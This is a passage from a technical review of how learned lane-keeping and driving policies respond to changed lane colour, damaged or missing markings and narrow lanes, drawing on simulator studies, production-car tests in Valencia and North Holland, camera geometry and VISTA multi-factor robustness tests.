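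Suppose w is 0.7 and the response is roughly proportional to the shift. If the tester moves the lines of a 3.0 metre lane one metre to the left and changes nothing else, the car should settle about 0.7 metres to the left, 30 centimetres from the centre of the new lane. A car 2 metres wide has 50 centimetres to spare on each side when centred, so it crosses no line. The infraction count is therefore zero, even though nearly a third of the response comes from something other than the paint. For this reason, a conflict test for steering should record the car's position as well as its infractions.

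Road works create realistic conflicts because old and new lane lines can lead in different directions. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle et al., 2026) lists the temporary lines as yellow in the Nordic and German-speaking countries, yellow or orange in China, and white or yellow in the United States. Its simulated work zones can switch between regional colours and include a layout in which temporary lines shift the lane sideways. On a German road, the correct response is to follow the yellow lines, because they override white ones, but in the United States colour alone may not show which lines apply.

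The channel explanation applies less directly to real images and to PilotNet. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that real images rarely contain pure colours, so a line visible in one channel will usually be visible in the others. PilotNet also receives its images as one brightness channel and two colour channels instead of red, green and blue. Repainting a white line yellow would mainly change the two colour channels and barely alter the brightness channel.

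### How many agents to train

Driving policies trained with different random seeds can perform differently. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained the same camera-based policy 12 times and estimated that its success rate varied by 23% on empty roads and 42% in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reduced these figures to 4% and 38%. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020), five copies of that policy all started from ImageNet training and differed only in the random order of their training data, yet the best had twice the average success rate of the worst.

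Lane keeping resembles the empty-road case, so pretrained policies might vary little in ordinary skill, but they could still react differently to a new lane colour. Nearly all the maze agents were competent at the task they had trained on, and their differences appeared only when the colours changed. We don't know whether lane-keeping policies differ in the same way, because the driving studies measured success and not reliance on colour.

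A tester who examines only a few agents can easily miss a common reaction. If one training run in five produces a policy that follows yellow lines badly, the chance that three runs produce no such policy is 0.8³, or about 51%. Fourteen runs would give a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. The tester would need about 1,500 runs to have the same chance of finding a 1-in-512 outlier.

Few driving studies have the resources to train even fourteen agents. *MOVER* (2026), a study of a driving planner, used three training seeds with 220 routes each, but it reports each seed's results and compares methods within each seed, so readers can check whether a difference holds for all three agents or comes mainly from one. Repeated drives with each agent are also needed before attributing a difference to training, because *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) obtained driving scores of 53.7 and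 32.2 from the same CARLA scenario with the same evaluation seed.

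## Lane markings that were absent from training

Lane markings can differ from those in the training data in more than colour. Lines may be single instead of double, have gaps, or be replaced by a row of cones. These differences can easily accompany a change of colour, so a tester needs to know how much they matter by themselves. Four studies tested learned steering policies on unfamiliar, damaged or missing markings. None changed colour alone, and two removed most of the colour from the image before the policy received it.

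### Single lines after training on double lines

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA and then used them to steer a full-size car. Their standard policy received a small colour image from the front camera and a copy in which a separate network had labelled each pixel as road, road marking or anything else.

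The first policies were trained in two CARLA towns where all the road markings are double lines. On real footage, these policies did not respond to single lines. The problem disappeared after the researchers added their own maps with single lines to the training.

The paper covers this episode in one paragraph and does not report how many policies or clips were tested or how large the steering errors were. The test on recorded footage was not closed-loop, so nobody knows how often the car would have left its lane. The study also included more than 400 drives in the real car, but they compared other design choices and did not measure this failure.

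The cause is only partly clear. The new maps imitated the real test area and covered about half of the test routes, so they added similar bends and surroundings as well as single lines. Contrast and visibility also differed between the simulator and the real camera. Colour may have differed too, but the paper doesn't give the colours of the lines.

If the early policies used the labelled images, the failure could also have come from either network. The labelling network may have missed the single lines, or the policy may have ignored them after they were labelled. Looking at the labelled images would show which network failed.

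Osiński and colleagues normally varied the weather, image quality, brightness, noise and blur during training. None of these changes turns a double line into a single one, so a policy can train on a wide variety of images that never include a particular kind of marking.

To test line type alone, a tester could delete one line of each pair in an otherwise unchanged simulated town. This also halves the amount of paint, which can make the marking harder to see in an image only 134 pixels wide. A second test, with a single line as wide as the original pair, would help separate the effect of line type from that of visibility.

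### Damaged tape on a carpet

In *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020) measured the driving itself, using a small wheeled robot. They marked out nine closed roads, each about 76 centimetres wide, with tape on a carpeted floor. They collected about 40 hours of driving and 1.5 million images on six of the roads and kept the other three for testing. In a later paper on the same robot, *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration*, Graves, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) confirm that the training roads had no damaged or distracting markings.

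The agent learned in two stages, using only the recordings. First, a network learned to predict the robot's future distance from the lane centre and its angle to the road if the robot roughly repeated its last action. The network made eight such predictions over different time spans. A policy then learned to choose the steering and speed from these predictions, the current speed and the last action.

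For the damage test, the researchers degraded the tape on the three test roads. Each figure below appears to come from a single 300-second anticlockwise drive with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second. The last column gives the share of time that the robot's centre was more than 28.5 centimetres from the lane centre, three quarters of the way to the tape.

| Test road | Tape | Mean distance from centre | Time beyond 28.5 cm |
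|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Intact | 5.1 cm | 0% |
| Rectangle | Damaged | 5.2 cm | 0% |
| Oval | Intact | 10.5 cm | 1.5% |
| Oval | Damaged | 12.5 cm | 7.2% |
| Complex | Intact | 8.4 cm | 0% |
| Complex | Damaged | 11.9 cm | 9.4% |

The 2020 paper calls the last measure "near out of lane", while Graves and colleagues report the same percentages in 2021 as "out of lane". The later name fits better because at 28.5 centimetres the robot's centre is 9.5 centimetres from the tape, and the robot is more than 19 centimetres wide, so one side is already over the line. The measure also misses smaller crossings.

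Both papers describe the agent as robust to damaged tape. That is fair for the rectangle, the test road most like the training roads. But on the complex road, the robot spent about 28 of 300 seconds beyond the limit with damaged tape, compared with none when the tape was intact. Damaged tape may affect the agent more when the shape of the road is also unfamiliar, although three pairs of drives are too few to show this.

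The result for the oval is weaker than it looks, because the robot's mean distance from the centre was greater with intact tape and a top speed reduced to 0.25 metres per second (13.9 centimetres) than with damaged tape at the higher speed. On the slower drive, the robot also spent 3.3% of the time beyond the limit. The effect is clearer on the complex road, where the robot stayed within the limit throughout the slower drive on intact tape. But the damaged version of that road also contained distracting markings, so missing tape may not be the only cause.

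The tests on damaged tape included no other learned agent for comparison. A policy trained directly from images spent 54% of a clockwise drive beyond the limit on the intact rectangle, and the researchers judged it unsafe to test further.

The damage changed how much of the line was visible. The policy received only greyscale images, so this was not a test of colour.

### Cones, cylinders and solid lines

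Salvi and Krovi (2025), in *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation*, replaced the lane markings with two rows of orange cones and trained a policy in simulation to drive a four-wheeled robot between the rows. The track was a figure of eight at least 1.3 metres wide, and they shifted each cone randomly by up to 15 centimetres. The reward depended partly on the robot's distance from the true centre of the lane, which the simulator could calculate regardless of what the camera showed.

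Without further training, the policy then drove along tracks marked with cylinders or solid lines. The table gives its mean distance from the intended path.

| Radius of bend | Cones (training) | Cylinders | Solid lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 m | 7.4 cm | 16.2 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 2.5 to 5 m | 6.3 cm | 13.3 cm | 4.4 cm |
| 1.7 to 2.5 m | 8.0 cm | 9.6 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 1.25 to 1.7 m | 12.5 cm | 15.8 cm | 8.8 cm |
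| 1 to 1.25 m | 7.2 cm | 26.5 cm | 6.0 cm |

In Salvi and Krovi's figures, the error varied with the choice of marker, although they write that the choice made no noticeable difference. The error was 1.2 to 3.7 times as large with cylinders as with cones. With solid lines it was 16% to 36% smaller than with cones, probably because a continuous line has no gaps. A marking that was absent from training can therefore be easier to follow than the one the policy trained on.

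The average errors don't show how often the robot left the lane. Its wheels were about 52 centimetres apart, which leaves roughly 39 centimetres on each side in a 1.3 metre lane. The worst average error, 26.5 centimetres, is within that margin, but the robot may have gone beyond it at times. The study's simulation tests average 100 episodes per case, but the paper doesn't repeat that number for the marker comparison or report how much the errors varied.

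The researchers also tried to explain why the policy could follow new markers. The first part of its network compresses each image into 64 numbers, and the researchers compared these numbers across more than 36,000 simulated images. The distributions for cylinders and solid lines were close to the distribution for cones, which suggested that the compression discarded the marker's shape and kept the curve of the track. The robot still drove less accurately between cylinders, so similar numbers do not guarantee similar driving.

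For the real robot, the paper shows the new markers only in pictures and videos. It does report that the policy's mean error rose by 0.45 metres when some of the cones were removed from a real track, and by 1.03 metres when the camera image was blurred. These figures are hard to interpret because the error on the unaltered track was 0.73 metres in one test and 0.99 metres in another. In a lane about 1.5 metres wide, an average error of 0.73 metres would put the middle of the robot almost on the row of cones, so part of the error may come from the positioning system.

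One of the simpler controllers used for comparison steered towards the middle of whatever markers the camera could see. When the cones on one side disappeared, this midpoint shifted to the remaining row, and the robot drove along that row instead of between the two. Removing the markings on one side can therefore cause a different error from removing both, so a tester should test the two conditions separately.

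### How edge detection hides a colour change

The success with solid lines is not evidence about how the policy handles colour, because the policy received images without colour. In the marker tests, a standard method called Canny edge detection first turned each image into a black-and-white drawing of outlines. The method keeps the points where brightness changes most sharply and discards everything else.

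A simplified example shows the effect on lane paint. Software commonly calculates brightness from the red, green and blue values as

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Suppose a grey road has a brightness of 100 and an edge detector ignores differences below 50. A pure white line has a brightness of 255 and a pure yellow one about 226. Both differ from the road by more than 50, so the detector produces the same outline for each. A pure red line has a brightness of about 76, only 24 below the road's, so the detector produces no outline.

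In this example, changing the lane lines from white to yellow leaves the policy's input unchanged, while changing them to red removes them from the input. The red test would look like a colour test to the tester, but it would test how the policy handles missing markings.

The same reasoning applies to any preprocessing. Let g be the preprocessing, π the policy, x an image with white lines and y the same image with yellow lines. Then

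if g(x) = g(y), then π(g(x)) = π(g(y))

This holds for every fixed policy that depends only on the current processed image, including a network with random weights. Passing the test shows that the complete system tolerates yellow paint, which is useful for deployment, but it does not show what the policy learned about colour.

In the cone study, the preprocessing may also have changed when the markers did. Salvi and Krovi say that during training they separated the cones from the background and converted the result to a binary image, but they mention edge detection only for the new markers.

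Some sensors do not record colour. In *Indirect and Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks for End-to-End Control*, Bing, Meschede and colleagues (2020) used a simulated event camera, which registers only changes in brightness. For one of their lane-keeping controllers, they also ignored whether a point had become lighter or darker, so a white line on a dark road and a dark line on a white road could give the policy the same input.

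Cropping can also hide a change from the network. The steering network in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) takes colour images, but the software first removes the top 204 of their 503 rows. Recolouring a building that appears only in those rows could not affect the steering, so it would be useless as a control for recoloured lane lines.

Testers can check for all these problems before any driving by saving the images that reach the policy in both setups and subtracting one from the other. If the images are identical, the test provides no information about the policy.

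### Missing lines in snow

A road without lane markings is an out-of-distribution test only if the policy was trained entirely on roads with markings. The steering network in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* was trained on 150 drives, then drove on a 450-metre public street without lane markings. If the training drives also took place on unmarked streets, the missing markings did not make this an out-of-distribution test.

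*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie, 2025) describes four lane-keeping controllers trained in CARLA with artificial snowflakes added to the camera images and lane markings randomly removed on one or both sides. The researchers set the friction between tyres and road at 0.6 in training and lowered it to 0.5 for the test, which covered 50 random routes on the same four maps. The test therefore measured driving on a more slippery road, with lane markings and visual disturbances of the kinds already used in training.

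Three of the controllers used a separate network to estimate the centre line of the lane. The fourth, AR-CADPG, processed the camera image itself. It had also trained against an adversary, a second network that learned to make the driving worse and contributed 10% of each steering and speed command.

AR-CADPG had the smallest error, with a root mean square distance of 0.23 metres from the lane centre. The simplest controller's error was 0.42 metres. The standard deviations were 0.11 and 0.22 metres, and together these figures show what kind of error it was, because

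(root mean square error)² = (mean error)² + (standard deviation)²

The mean error works out to about √(0.23² − 0.11²) = 0.20 metres for AR-CADPG and about 0.36 metres for the simplest controller. These values are rough because the published figures are averages over 50 routes, but they suggest that the cars mostly drove steadily to one side of the centre, with little weaving.

The study does not report infraction counts, although the simulator ended an episode whenever the car crashed or changed lanes. If a controller left its lane early, only its driving before that point would count toward its error, which could make the error look smaller.

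Besides the camera image, the controllers' inputs included the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The paper doesn't explain where these values came from during the simulated test. If the simulator supplied them, a policy could stay in its lane with the camera switched off. Repeating the drives with a blank image would show whether AR-CADPG needed the markings.

Aghdasian and colleagues also tested a small car on mats with missing lane segments, artificial snow and patches of oil. They had first adjusted the policies using real drives. They report that AR-CADPG followed the path more steadily than another of their controllers, but give no measurements.

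The lines kept their original colour in all of these tests. Snowflakes reduced visibility, deleted markings left the controllers less to follow, and lower friction changed how the car responded to steering. Because there was no snow-free baseline, the results can be used to rank the four controllers but not to measure how much any of these changes harmed them.

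## Narrow lanes and production lane-keeping cars

The driving tests described so far changed how the road looked but not how much room the car had. Most of the real-road evidence about lane width comes from production cars, whose makers don't publish how the lane-keeping systems work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the steering is learned. The width at which one of these cars fails is specific to that car. The methods used to find that width, and the arguments about why the car fails there, are more useful for testing learned policies.

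### Eighty-one lanes in Valencia

In *The Influence of Lane Width on Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, García and Camacho-Torregrosa (2020) tested a 2017 BMW 520d on a ring road in Valencia. The test covered 81 lanes on 12 straight sections, with widths from 2.28 to 3.80 metres. The same driver drove each lane at least ten times, near the speed limit of 50 km/h, in daylight and good weather. A camera beside the driver's head filmed the road, the dashboard and the steering wheel. The researchers used the film to score each pass 1 if the automatic steering kept control and 0 if it handed control back to the driver.

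The automatic steering never held in lanes narrower than 2.50 metres and always held in lanes wider than 2.75 metres. When the researchers grouped the lanes into 5-centimetre bands, they found that automatic and human steering were equally likely at 2.72 metres.

On one six-lane section, for example, automatic steering held on all ten passes in the four lanes between 2.89 and 2.94 metres wide, on six passes in a 2.60 metre lane and on one pass in a 2.50 metre lane. Ten successes out of ten do not prove that a lane is safe, since a system that fails one time in four would still manage ten in a row about 6% of the time. The claim that the steering always held has stronger support because it combines results from many wide lanes.

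The 2.60 metre lane is harder to explain. The steering succeeded there on six of ten passes, although the lane is 12 centimetres narrower than the even-odds width. García and Camacho-Torregrosa report that the steering failed every time in a cluster of wider lanes, just under 2.75 metres. They suspect that some fixed property of those lanes, such as the pattern or thickness of the markings, combined with the width to cause the failures. In the 2.60 metre lane, the steering failed on the first pass and the last three. If the order were random, the six successes would be consecutive in only 5 of 210 possible orders, so something that changed between trips, such as sunlight, may also have affected the results. However, this is only one of 81 lanes, and unusual patterns are easy to find when searching the data afterwards.

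The researchers list several factors they did not control: the pattern, gaps, visibility and colour (white or yellow) of the markings, as well as dust, shadows and glare. If the narrow lanes had more yellow lines than the wide ones, an effect of colour would look like an effect of width. Traffic may have affected the results too. BMW says the traffic jam assistant in its larger 7 Series also steers towards the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 70 km/h. If the 520d does the same, a car in front could have helped it through some of the narrow lanes.

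The score also measures handovers rather than infractions. A car that hands over control in every narrow lane may never cross a line, because a human is steering by then. Most learned policies in simulators cannot hand over and would keep driving. The Valencia thresholds show where this system stopped steering, which could be well before the point where it would have left the lane.

### Why the car handed back control

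García and Camacho-Torregrosa offer two explanations. The camera system may be unable to interpret narrow lanes accurately, or the steering controller may need a certain amount of free space. In a 2.75-metre lane, the centred car had 44 centimetres on each side, or 31 centimetres counting the mirrors. In a 2.50-metre lane, it had about 32 centimetres on each side, not counting the mirrors.

The same system on a wider vehicle would help to separate the explanations. If the camera is the problem, the threshold should stay at 2.75 metres whatever the vehicle. If the controller needs free space, the threshold should rise with the vehicle's width:

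required lane width = vehicle width + 0.88 m

For a truck 2.55 metres wide, this gives 3.43 metres. The researchers' calculation, which includes mirrors, gives 3.48 metres. They had not run this test, which would be hard to do with two ordinary cars. If one car were 10 centimetres wider than the other, its threshold should be only 10 centimetres higher, less than half of the 25-centimetre band in which the BMW's results were mixed. The tester would need many lanes with similar markings and widths within that band.

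A simpler possibility is that the manufacturer programmed in a minimum width. In a training manual for the 7 Series, BMW (2015) states that a lane must have an average width of more than 2.5 metres for the camera system to evaluate it. This matches the width below which the 520d, a different model, never steered by itself. BMW's Canadian website also mentions lanes that are too narrow as a case where the system's requirements are no longer met. Other manufacturers set limits as well. *Operating conditions for each function*, a page from a Lexus owner's manual, gives a working range of about 2.8 to 4.0 metres for lane keeping, so a lane can also be too wide.

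A programmed limit would explain the complete failure below 2.50 metres, but it would not by itself explain the mixed results up to 2.75 metres. Errors in the car's estimate of the width could account for some of them. The width also depends on where it is measured. If the researchers measured between the centres of two 10-centimetre-thick lines and the car measured between their inner edges, the car's figure would be 10 centimetres smaller.

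Fresh, high-contrast paint might distinguish a programmed limit from a camera problem, because it should help a camera that struggles to interpret narrow lanes but make little difference to a fixed rule about width. Testing the system on a wider vehicle would not distinguish them, because both predict an unchanged threshold. If the cause is a programmed limit, the manufacturer chose the lower threshold, so it is not evidence of how well the car could have driven.

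### A Volkswagen in the Netherlands

Reddy, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, found that another car, a Volkswagen e-Golf with automatic lane keeping, kept steering in lanes narrower than 2.50 metres. They drove it around the province of North Holland in March 2019, along with a Toyota Auris that could only warn its driver. Cameras on both sides of the Volkswagen measured the distance from its wheels to the lines once per second.

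The Volkswagen e-Golf is about 1.80 metres wide, only 7 centimetres narrower than the BMW. If it needed as much free space as the BMW, its threshold for reliable steering would be about 2.68 metres, so its smaller body can't fully explain why it kept steering below 2.50 metres. The Volkswagen was also driven faster. Its system worked only above about 60 km/h, so the researchers left out slower driving, whereas the BMW drove near 50 km/h. Reddy and colleagues report where the Volkswagen drove in narrow lanes but not how often it handed back control there, so its success rate can't be compared with the BMW's.

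In lanes up to 2.50 metres wide, the Volkswagen drove about 6 centimetres further left than in wider lanes, and it swayed less. Reddy and colleagues classed this as low performance because of the car's average position. The car would have scored better in the narrow lanes on a test that measured only sway. The researchers think the manufacturer may have intended the shift, and note that human drivers also move away from the road edge in narrow lanes.

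The measurements don't fit another possible explanation for the shift, that the car was keeping a fixed distance from the right-hand line. Such a car would end up 10 centimetres further left of the lane centre for every 20 centimetres of lost lane width. Instead, the car's position differed by 6 to 8 centimetres between the narrowest lanes and each of the four wider groups, with no significant differences among the wider groups. The position seems to change abruptly at a lane width of about 2.50 metres, because of either a separate rule in the software or something else the narrow roads had in common.

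The evidence for this step comes from a single daytime session. The statistical analysis also used readings taken one second apart, and a car's position changes little in a second, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of readings. There were too few measurements to include lane width in the analysis of line detection, so the study can't show whether the system detected lane lines less reliably in narrow lanes.

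The Volkswagen sometimes followed strips of repaired asphalt instead of the lane markings. At other times it treated the boundary between the road and the grass as a line and drove very close to the verge. Reddy and colleagues conclude that these systems look for any suitable line. The CarRacing agent that crossed into a fake lane behaved similarly. This is a problem for width tests on real roads because the old road edge remains visible when road workers move the painted lines inwards, and a car may stay centred between the wrong pair of lines.

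### Separating perception from control

A larger study used signals from inside the cars to find out why lane keeping failed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, analysed a collection of more than 280 hours of driving that covers over 60 car models. They compared each car's internal messages with video and with lane measurements from openpilot, an independent driving system that watched the same road. They then sorted failures into three stages:

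- Perception finds the lane lines. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left, because there was too little contrast between paint and road.
- Planning chooses a path. At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly but still moved 0.4 metres to the left, and later its lane keeping disengaged.
- Control carries out the steering. In a sharp left-hand bend, the same model could not turn quickly enough and ended up 1.2 metres too far right.

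Wang and colleagues attribute the control failure to safety limits on steering force or on how fast the steering angle can change. Such limits matter in bends, so they probably did not cause the handovers in Valencia, where all the test lanes were straight.

The most common factors in the failures were faded lines, low contrast and sharp bends. The study did not analyse lane width, so its absence from this list is not evidence that width is harmless. The failure criteria would also have made it hard to compare widths. The study counted any handover, or any position more than 0.65 metres from the lane centre, as a critical failure. At 0.65 metres from the centre of a 3.75 metre lane, a car as wide as the BMW would still be nearly 30 centimetres inside the line, but in a 2.50 metre lane it would have crossed the line after drifting half as far.

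The car could not detect white lane lines properly against the pale road, even though white is the standard colour for lane paint. Testers who change the line colour should therefore report its contrast with the road as well as its name.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the dashboard display is not reliable enough to separate perception failures from control failures. If the display shows that the car has detected the lines just before it hands over control, that is not good evidence that the camera was working. The study compared the displayed status with openpilot's confidence in the lane lines and with the driver's steering force, over 39,800 seconds of difficult driving by 13 production models.

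Because no one had recorded whether the lines were actually visible in each second, Yang and colleagues used a statistical model that treats all three signals as imperfect signs of the same hidden condition and estimates how often each is right. By this estimate, the displays showed a loss of detection in only 47% of the seconds when the lines were hard to perceive. The figure was 79% for the one Honda model and less than half for the Toyota and Hyundai models.

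These percentages depend heavily on openpilot, because the hidden condition in the model closely follows openpilot's confidence. A car's own camera may sometimes detect lines that openpilot misses, and the display would then be correct. But makes differ widely, and the vehicle model alone predicted the display almost as well as the vehicle model and driving conditions together (0.73 alone and 0.80 with everything included, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). A display that shows a detected lane therefore doesn't rule out a perception failure, and two cars with different displays may be perceiving the road equally well.

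Learned policies in a simulator usually have no such display, but testers can save the images and commands. However, a network that turns images straight into steering may have no separate stages to inspect, so the tester has to find the cause by changing the picture and the available space independently.

### Learned policies on three lane widths

In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) trained groups of simulated cars to cooperate in traffic on lanes 3.5 metres wide, then tested the learned policies without retraining on lanes 3.25 and 4 metres wide. The table gives the share of cars that succeeded, meaning that they reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road.

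| Lane width | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck | Tollgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3.5 m (training) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 m | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Narrowing the lanes had a clear effect only at the intersection, where failures rose from 3% to 10%. Ahmad and colleagues say that cars changing lanes sometimes got stuck until time ran out, or hit the road boundary. The reported spreads are 4 percentage points at the training width and 3 on the narrower lanes. If these are standard deviations over five training seeds, the increase in failures is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

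The change in width was small. For a car 2 metres wide, the margin on each side falls from 75 to 62.5 centimetres, which is still more than the BMW had in any lane where its steering failed. The researchers also counted only complete failures, so a car that crossed a lane line and returned would still count as a success, and the table does not show lane infractions.

These policies also had help that a camera-based policy normally lacks. Each car first chose a skill, such as changing lanes, and then calculated its steering and acceleration under explicit safety constraints. One constraint kept the car inside the road boundary, and a constraint of this kind adjusts automatically when the boundary moves. When the researchers randomly switched it off half the time, with lanes at their normal width, success fell from 99% to 60% at the roundabout and to 55% at the bottleneck. The good results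 on narrow lanes may therefore be due more to the constraints than to what the networks learned.

### Why one camera confuses width with height

A policy that drives from a single camera has to judge the width of the lane from the picture. Suppose the camera looks straight ahead along a flat, straight road. It is at height H above the road, and a point on a lane line is at distance D ahead and distance X to the side. With a focal length f, the point appears in the image at

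x = f × X / D and y = f × H / D

where x is its distance to the side of the image centre and y its distance below it. *Road Curb Detection and Localization with Monocular Forward-view Vehicle Camera* (2020) uses the formula for y to calculate how far away a point on the road is. Dividing the first formula by the second removes both f and D:

x / y = X / H

Every point on the line has the same ratio, so the line appears straight, and its slope depends only on its sideways distance divided by the camera height.

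When a camera is 1.2 metres above the middle of a 3.75 metre lane, each line is 1.875 metres to the side, and the ratio of that distance to the camera's height is 1.56. In a 3.0 metre lane, the ratio is 1.25. Raising the camera to 1.5 metres in the wider lane also gives 1.25, so the lines have the same slope in the image as those of the narrower lane seen from 1.2 metres. Likewise, widening the lane changes the slope in the same way as lowering the camera.

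This is an example of a general limit of single cameras. According to *The Earth ain't Flat* (2018), lengths estimated from a single moving camera are correct only up to an unknown common multiplier. The multiplier can be found from the true size of a road marking or the height of the camera. The camera in a given car has a fixed height, so a learned policy could in principle work out the lane width from the slopes. But a policy trained on only one lane width did not need to learn this.

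Software that assumes a standard lane width can overestimate distances in a narrow lane. *Online Extrinsic Camera Calibration for Temporally Consistent IPM Using Lane Boundary Observations* (2020) estimates the camera's height from a known lane width. If such a method assumed a width of 3.75 metres in a lane that was 3.0 metres wide, it would estimate the height as 1.5 metres instead of 1.2. Every distance calculated from that height would be 25% too long, so a car 40 centimetres off centre would appear to be 50 centimetres off. The controller might then steer too sharply even though the software had detected both lines perfectly.

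The BMW 520d in Valencia is probably less affected, because it had two cameras behind the mirror. BMW's 7 Series has two cameras about 20 centimetres apart and calculates distance from the difference between their views. Both are monochrome, so if the 520d had the same kind, line colour could affect it only through brightness.

A policy does not need to know the width to stay in the middle. Let W be the lane width and e the car's distance to the right of the centre. The left line is then W/2 + e away and the right line W/2 − e. If r_L and r_R are the ratios X / H for the two lines, then

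(r_L − r_R) / (r_L + r_R) = 2e / W

The camera height cancels out. A policy that steers until both lines have equal and opposite slopes will centre the car in a lane of any width, but one that keeps only the left line at its usual slope will put the car too far right in a narrow lane.

The geometry also complicates testing the same system on a truck, because a truck's camera is usually mounted higher, which makes the lane look narrower. A single-camera system that misreads narrow-looking lanes could then fail at a greater lane width on the truck than on the car. The free-space explanation predicts the same result, so the tester would have to keep the camera at the same height or correct for the difference to distinguish the two explanations.

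In a simulator, a tester can change how wide a lane looks without changing how much room the car has, by raising or lowering the camera. Suppose a policy was trained with a camera at 1.2 metres in 3.75 metre lanes and fails in 3.0 metre lanes. Raising the camera to 1.5 metres in a 3.75 metre lane makes the lane look narrow while the car keeps its normal room. Lowering it to 0.96 metres in a 3.0 metre lane gives the lane lines the same slopes in the image as in training, without adding any room. If the car leaves its lane only with the raised camera, the narrow appearance is the likely cause, whereas if it does so only with the lowered camera, lack of room is more likely.

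Moving the camera also changes the rest of the picture, including how thick the lines look. The tester can correct the line thickness by painting the lines 25% thicker when the camera goes up to 1.5 metres and 20% thinner when it goes down to 0.96 metres. Trees, kerbs and other vehicles will still look different, so an empty road with plain surroundings is the best place for this test.

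## Changing one, two or three conditions at once in the VISTA simulator

Some of the narrow lanes in Valencia may also have had worn or yellow lines, so the BMW's failures could have come from width alone or from width combined with something else. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) deliberately studied such combinations by training driving policies under one set of conditions, then changing one, two or three conditions at a time. They did not vary lane colour or lane width, but a test that crosses colour with width needs the same kind of design and can have the same problems.

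### A simulator made from recorded drives

Mallak and Maalouf used VISTA, a simulator that builds its pictures from video of real drives. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. At each step, the simulator calculates where the policy's steering has taken the car and finds the recorded frame closest to that position. It then projects the frame into three dimensions and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint. The test is therefore closed-loop, even though it uses recorded video.

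The same method can train a policy on views of the road after the car has drifted, paired with the steering that would bring it back. Amini and colleagues compared a camera policy trained this way with one trained only on human driving. The policy trained only on human driving had about a fifth of the other's steering error on recorded daytime images, but in closed-loop daytime tests it crashed at a rate of 8%, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained to recover.

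The drawback is that VISTA needs a new recording for most new conditions. To test night driving, the tester loads a drive recorded at night, possibly on another road. Other vehicles are an exception, because VISTA can add them to a recording as 3D models.

### Counting the changed factors

The study has five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Anywhere*, had already tested policies on nearly the same list of conditions. The newer study adds a way of counting. A k-factor shift is a setup that differs from the training setup in exactly k factors:

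k = Σ 1[eᵢ ≠ tᵢ]

Here eᵢ is the level of factor i in the test, tᵢ is its level in training, and the bracket is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Most of the policies were trained on rural roads on dry summer days with other cars. For them, an urban road on a dry summer night with other cars is a two-factor shift. If training used white lines on a wide lane, a test with yellow lines on a narrow lane would also be a two-factor shift.

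The formula gives every change the same weight, so light rain counts as much as a move from the countryside to the city. It also doesn't account for which combinations the tester can produce. The levels allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 setups, but the main comparison covers only the training setup and 15 others. Of those 15, five have one change, seven have two, and three have three. All the night setups are in summer, all the rain is in the city, and all the snow is in winter.

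### The protocol

Each policy drove 100 episodes per setup, and all policies in a comparison had the same routes and random seeds. An episode lasted at most 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or 6.7 seconds. This is short for a lane-keeping test, because a car drifting sideways at 17 centimetres per second moves only about 1.1 metres in that time.

Whether such a drift counts as a failure depends on the rule for leaving the lane. The example rule in VISTA's code, published by MIT CSAIL, counts the car as out of the lane when its centre is more than half a preset road width from the path of the recorded drive. If that width is 3.75 metres, a car 2 metres wide can have its side almost a metre over the line and still count as in the lane. Mallak and Maalouf don't give their exact limits. A closely related study, *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026), counted a drive as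 failed if the car crossed a lane boundary, hit or nearly hit something, or pointed more than 30 degrees away from the lane.

For each setup, Mallak and Maalouf added up the infractions, including collisions and departures from the lane or the road, over the 100 episodes. If an infraction ends the episode, this sum is mostly a count of failed drives. Failed drives are shorter, so the sum is not an infraction rate.

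They report success rates, which they define as the share of episodes that reach the full 200 steps. A figure such as 60.6% cannot come from 100 episodes if each counts only as a success or a failure. The published rates must either be averages over several sets of episodes or include partial credit for unfinished drives, as in the related study. With partial credit, a score of 60% could mean that six drives in ten succeeded or that every drive failed after four seconds.

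The researchers compared policies using paired tests, which are based on the difference between two policies on each matching episode. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the policies were equally good. Testers often accept a difference as real when p is below 0.05. At that threshold, 15 independent comparisons of two equally good policies have a 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, chance of producing at least one false positive.

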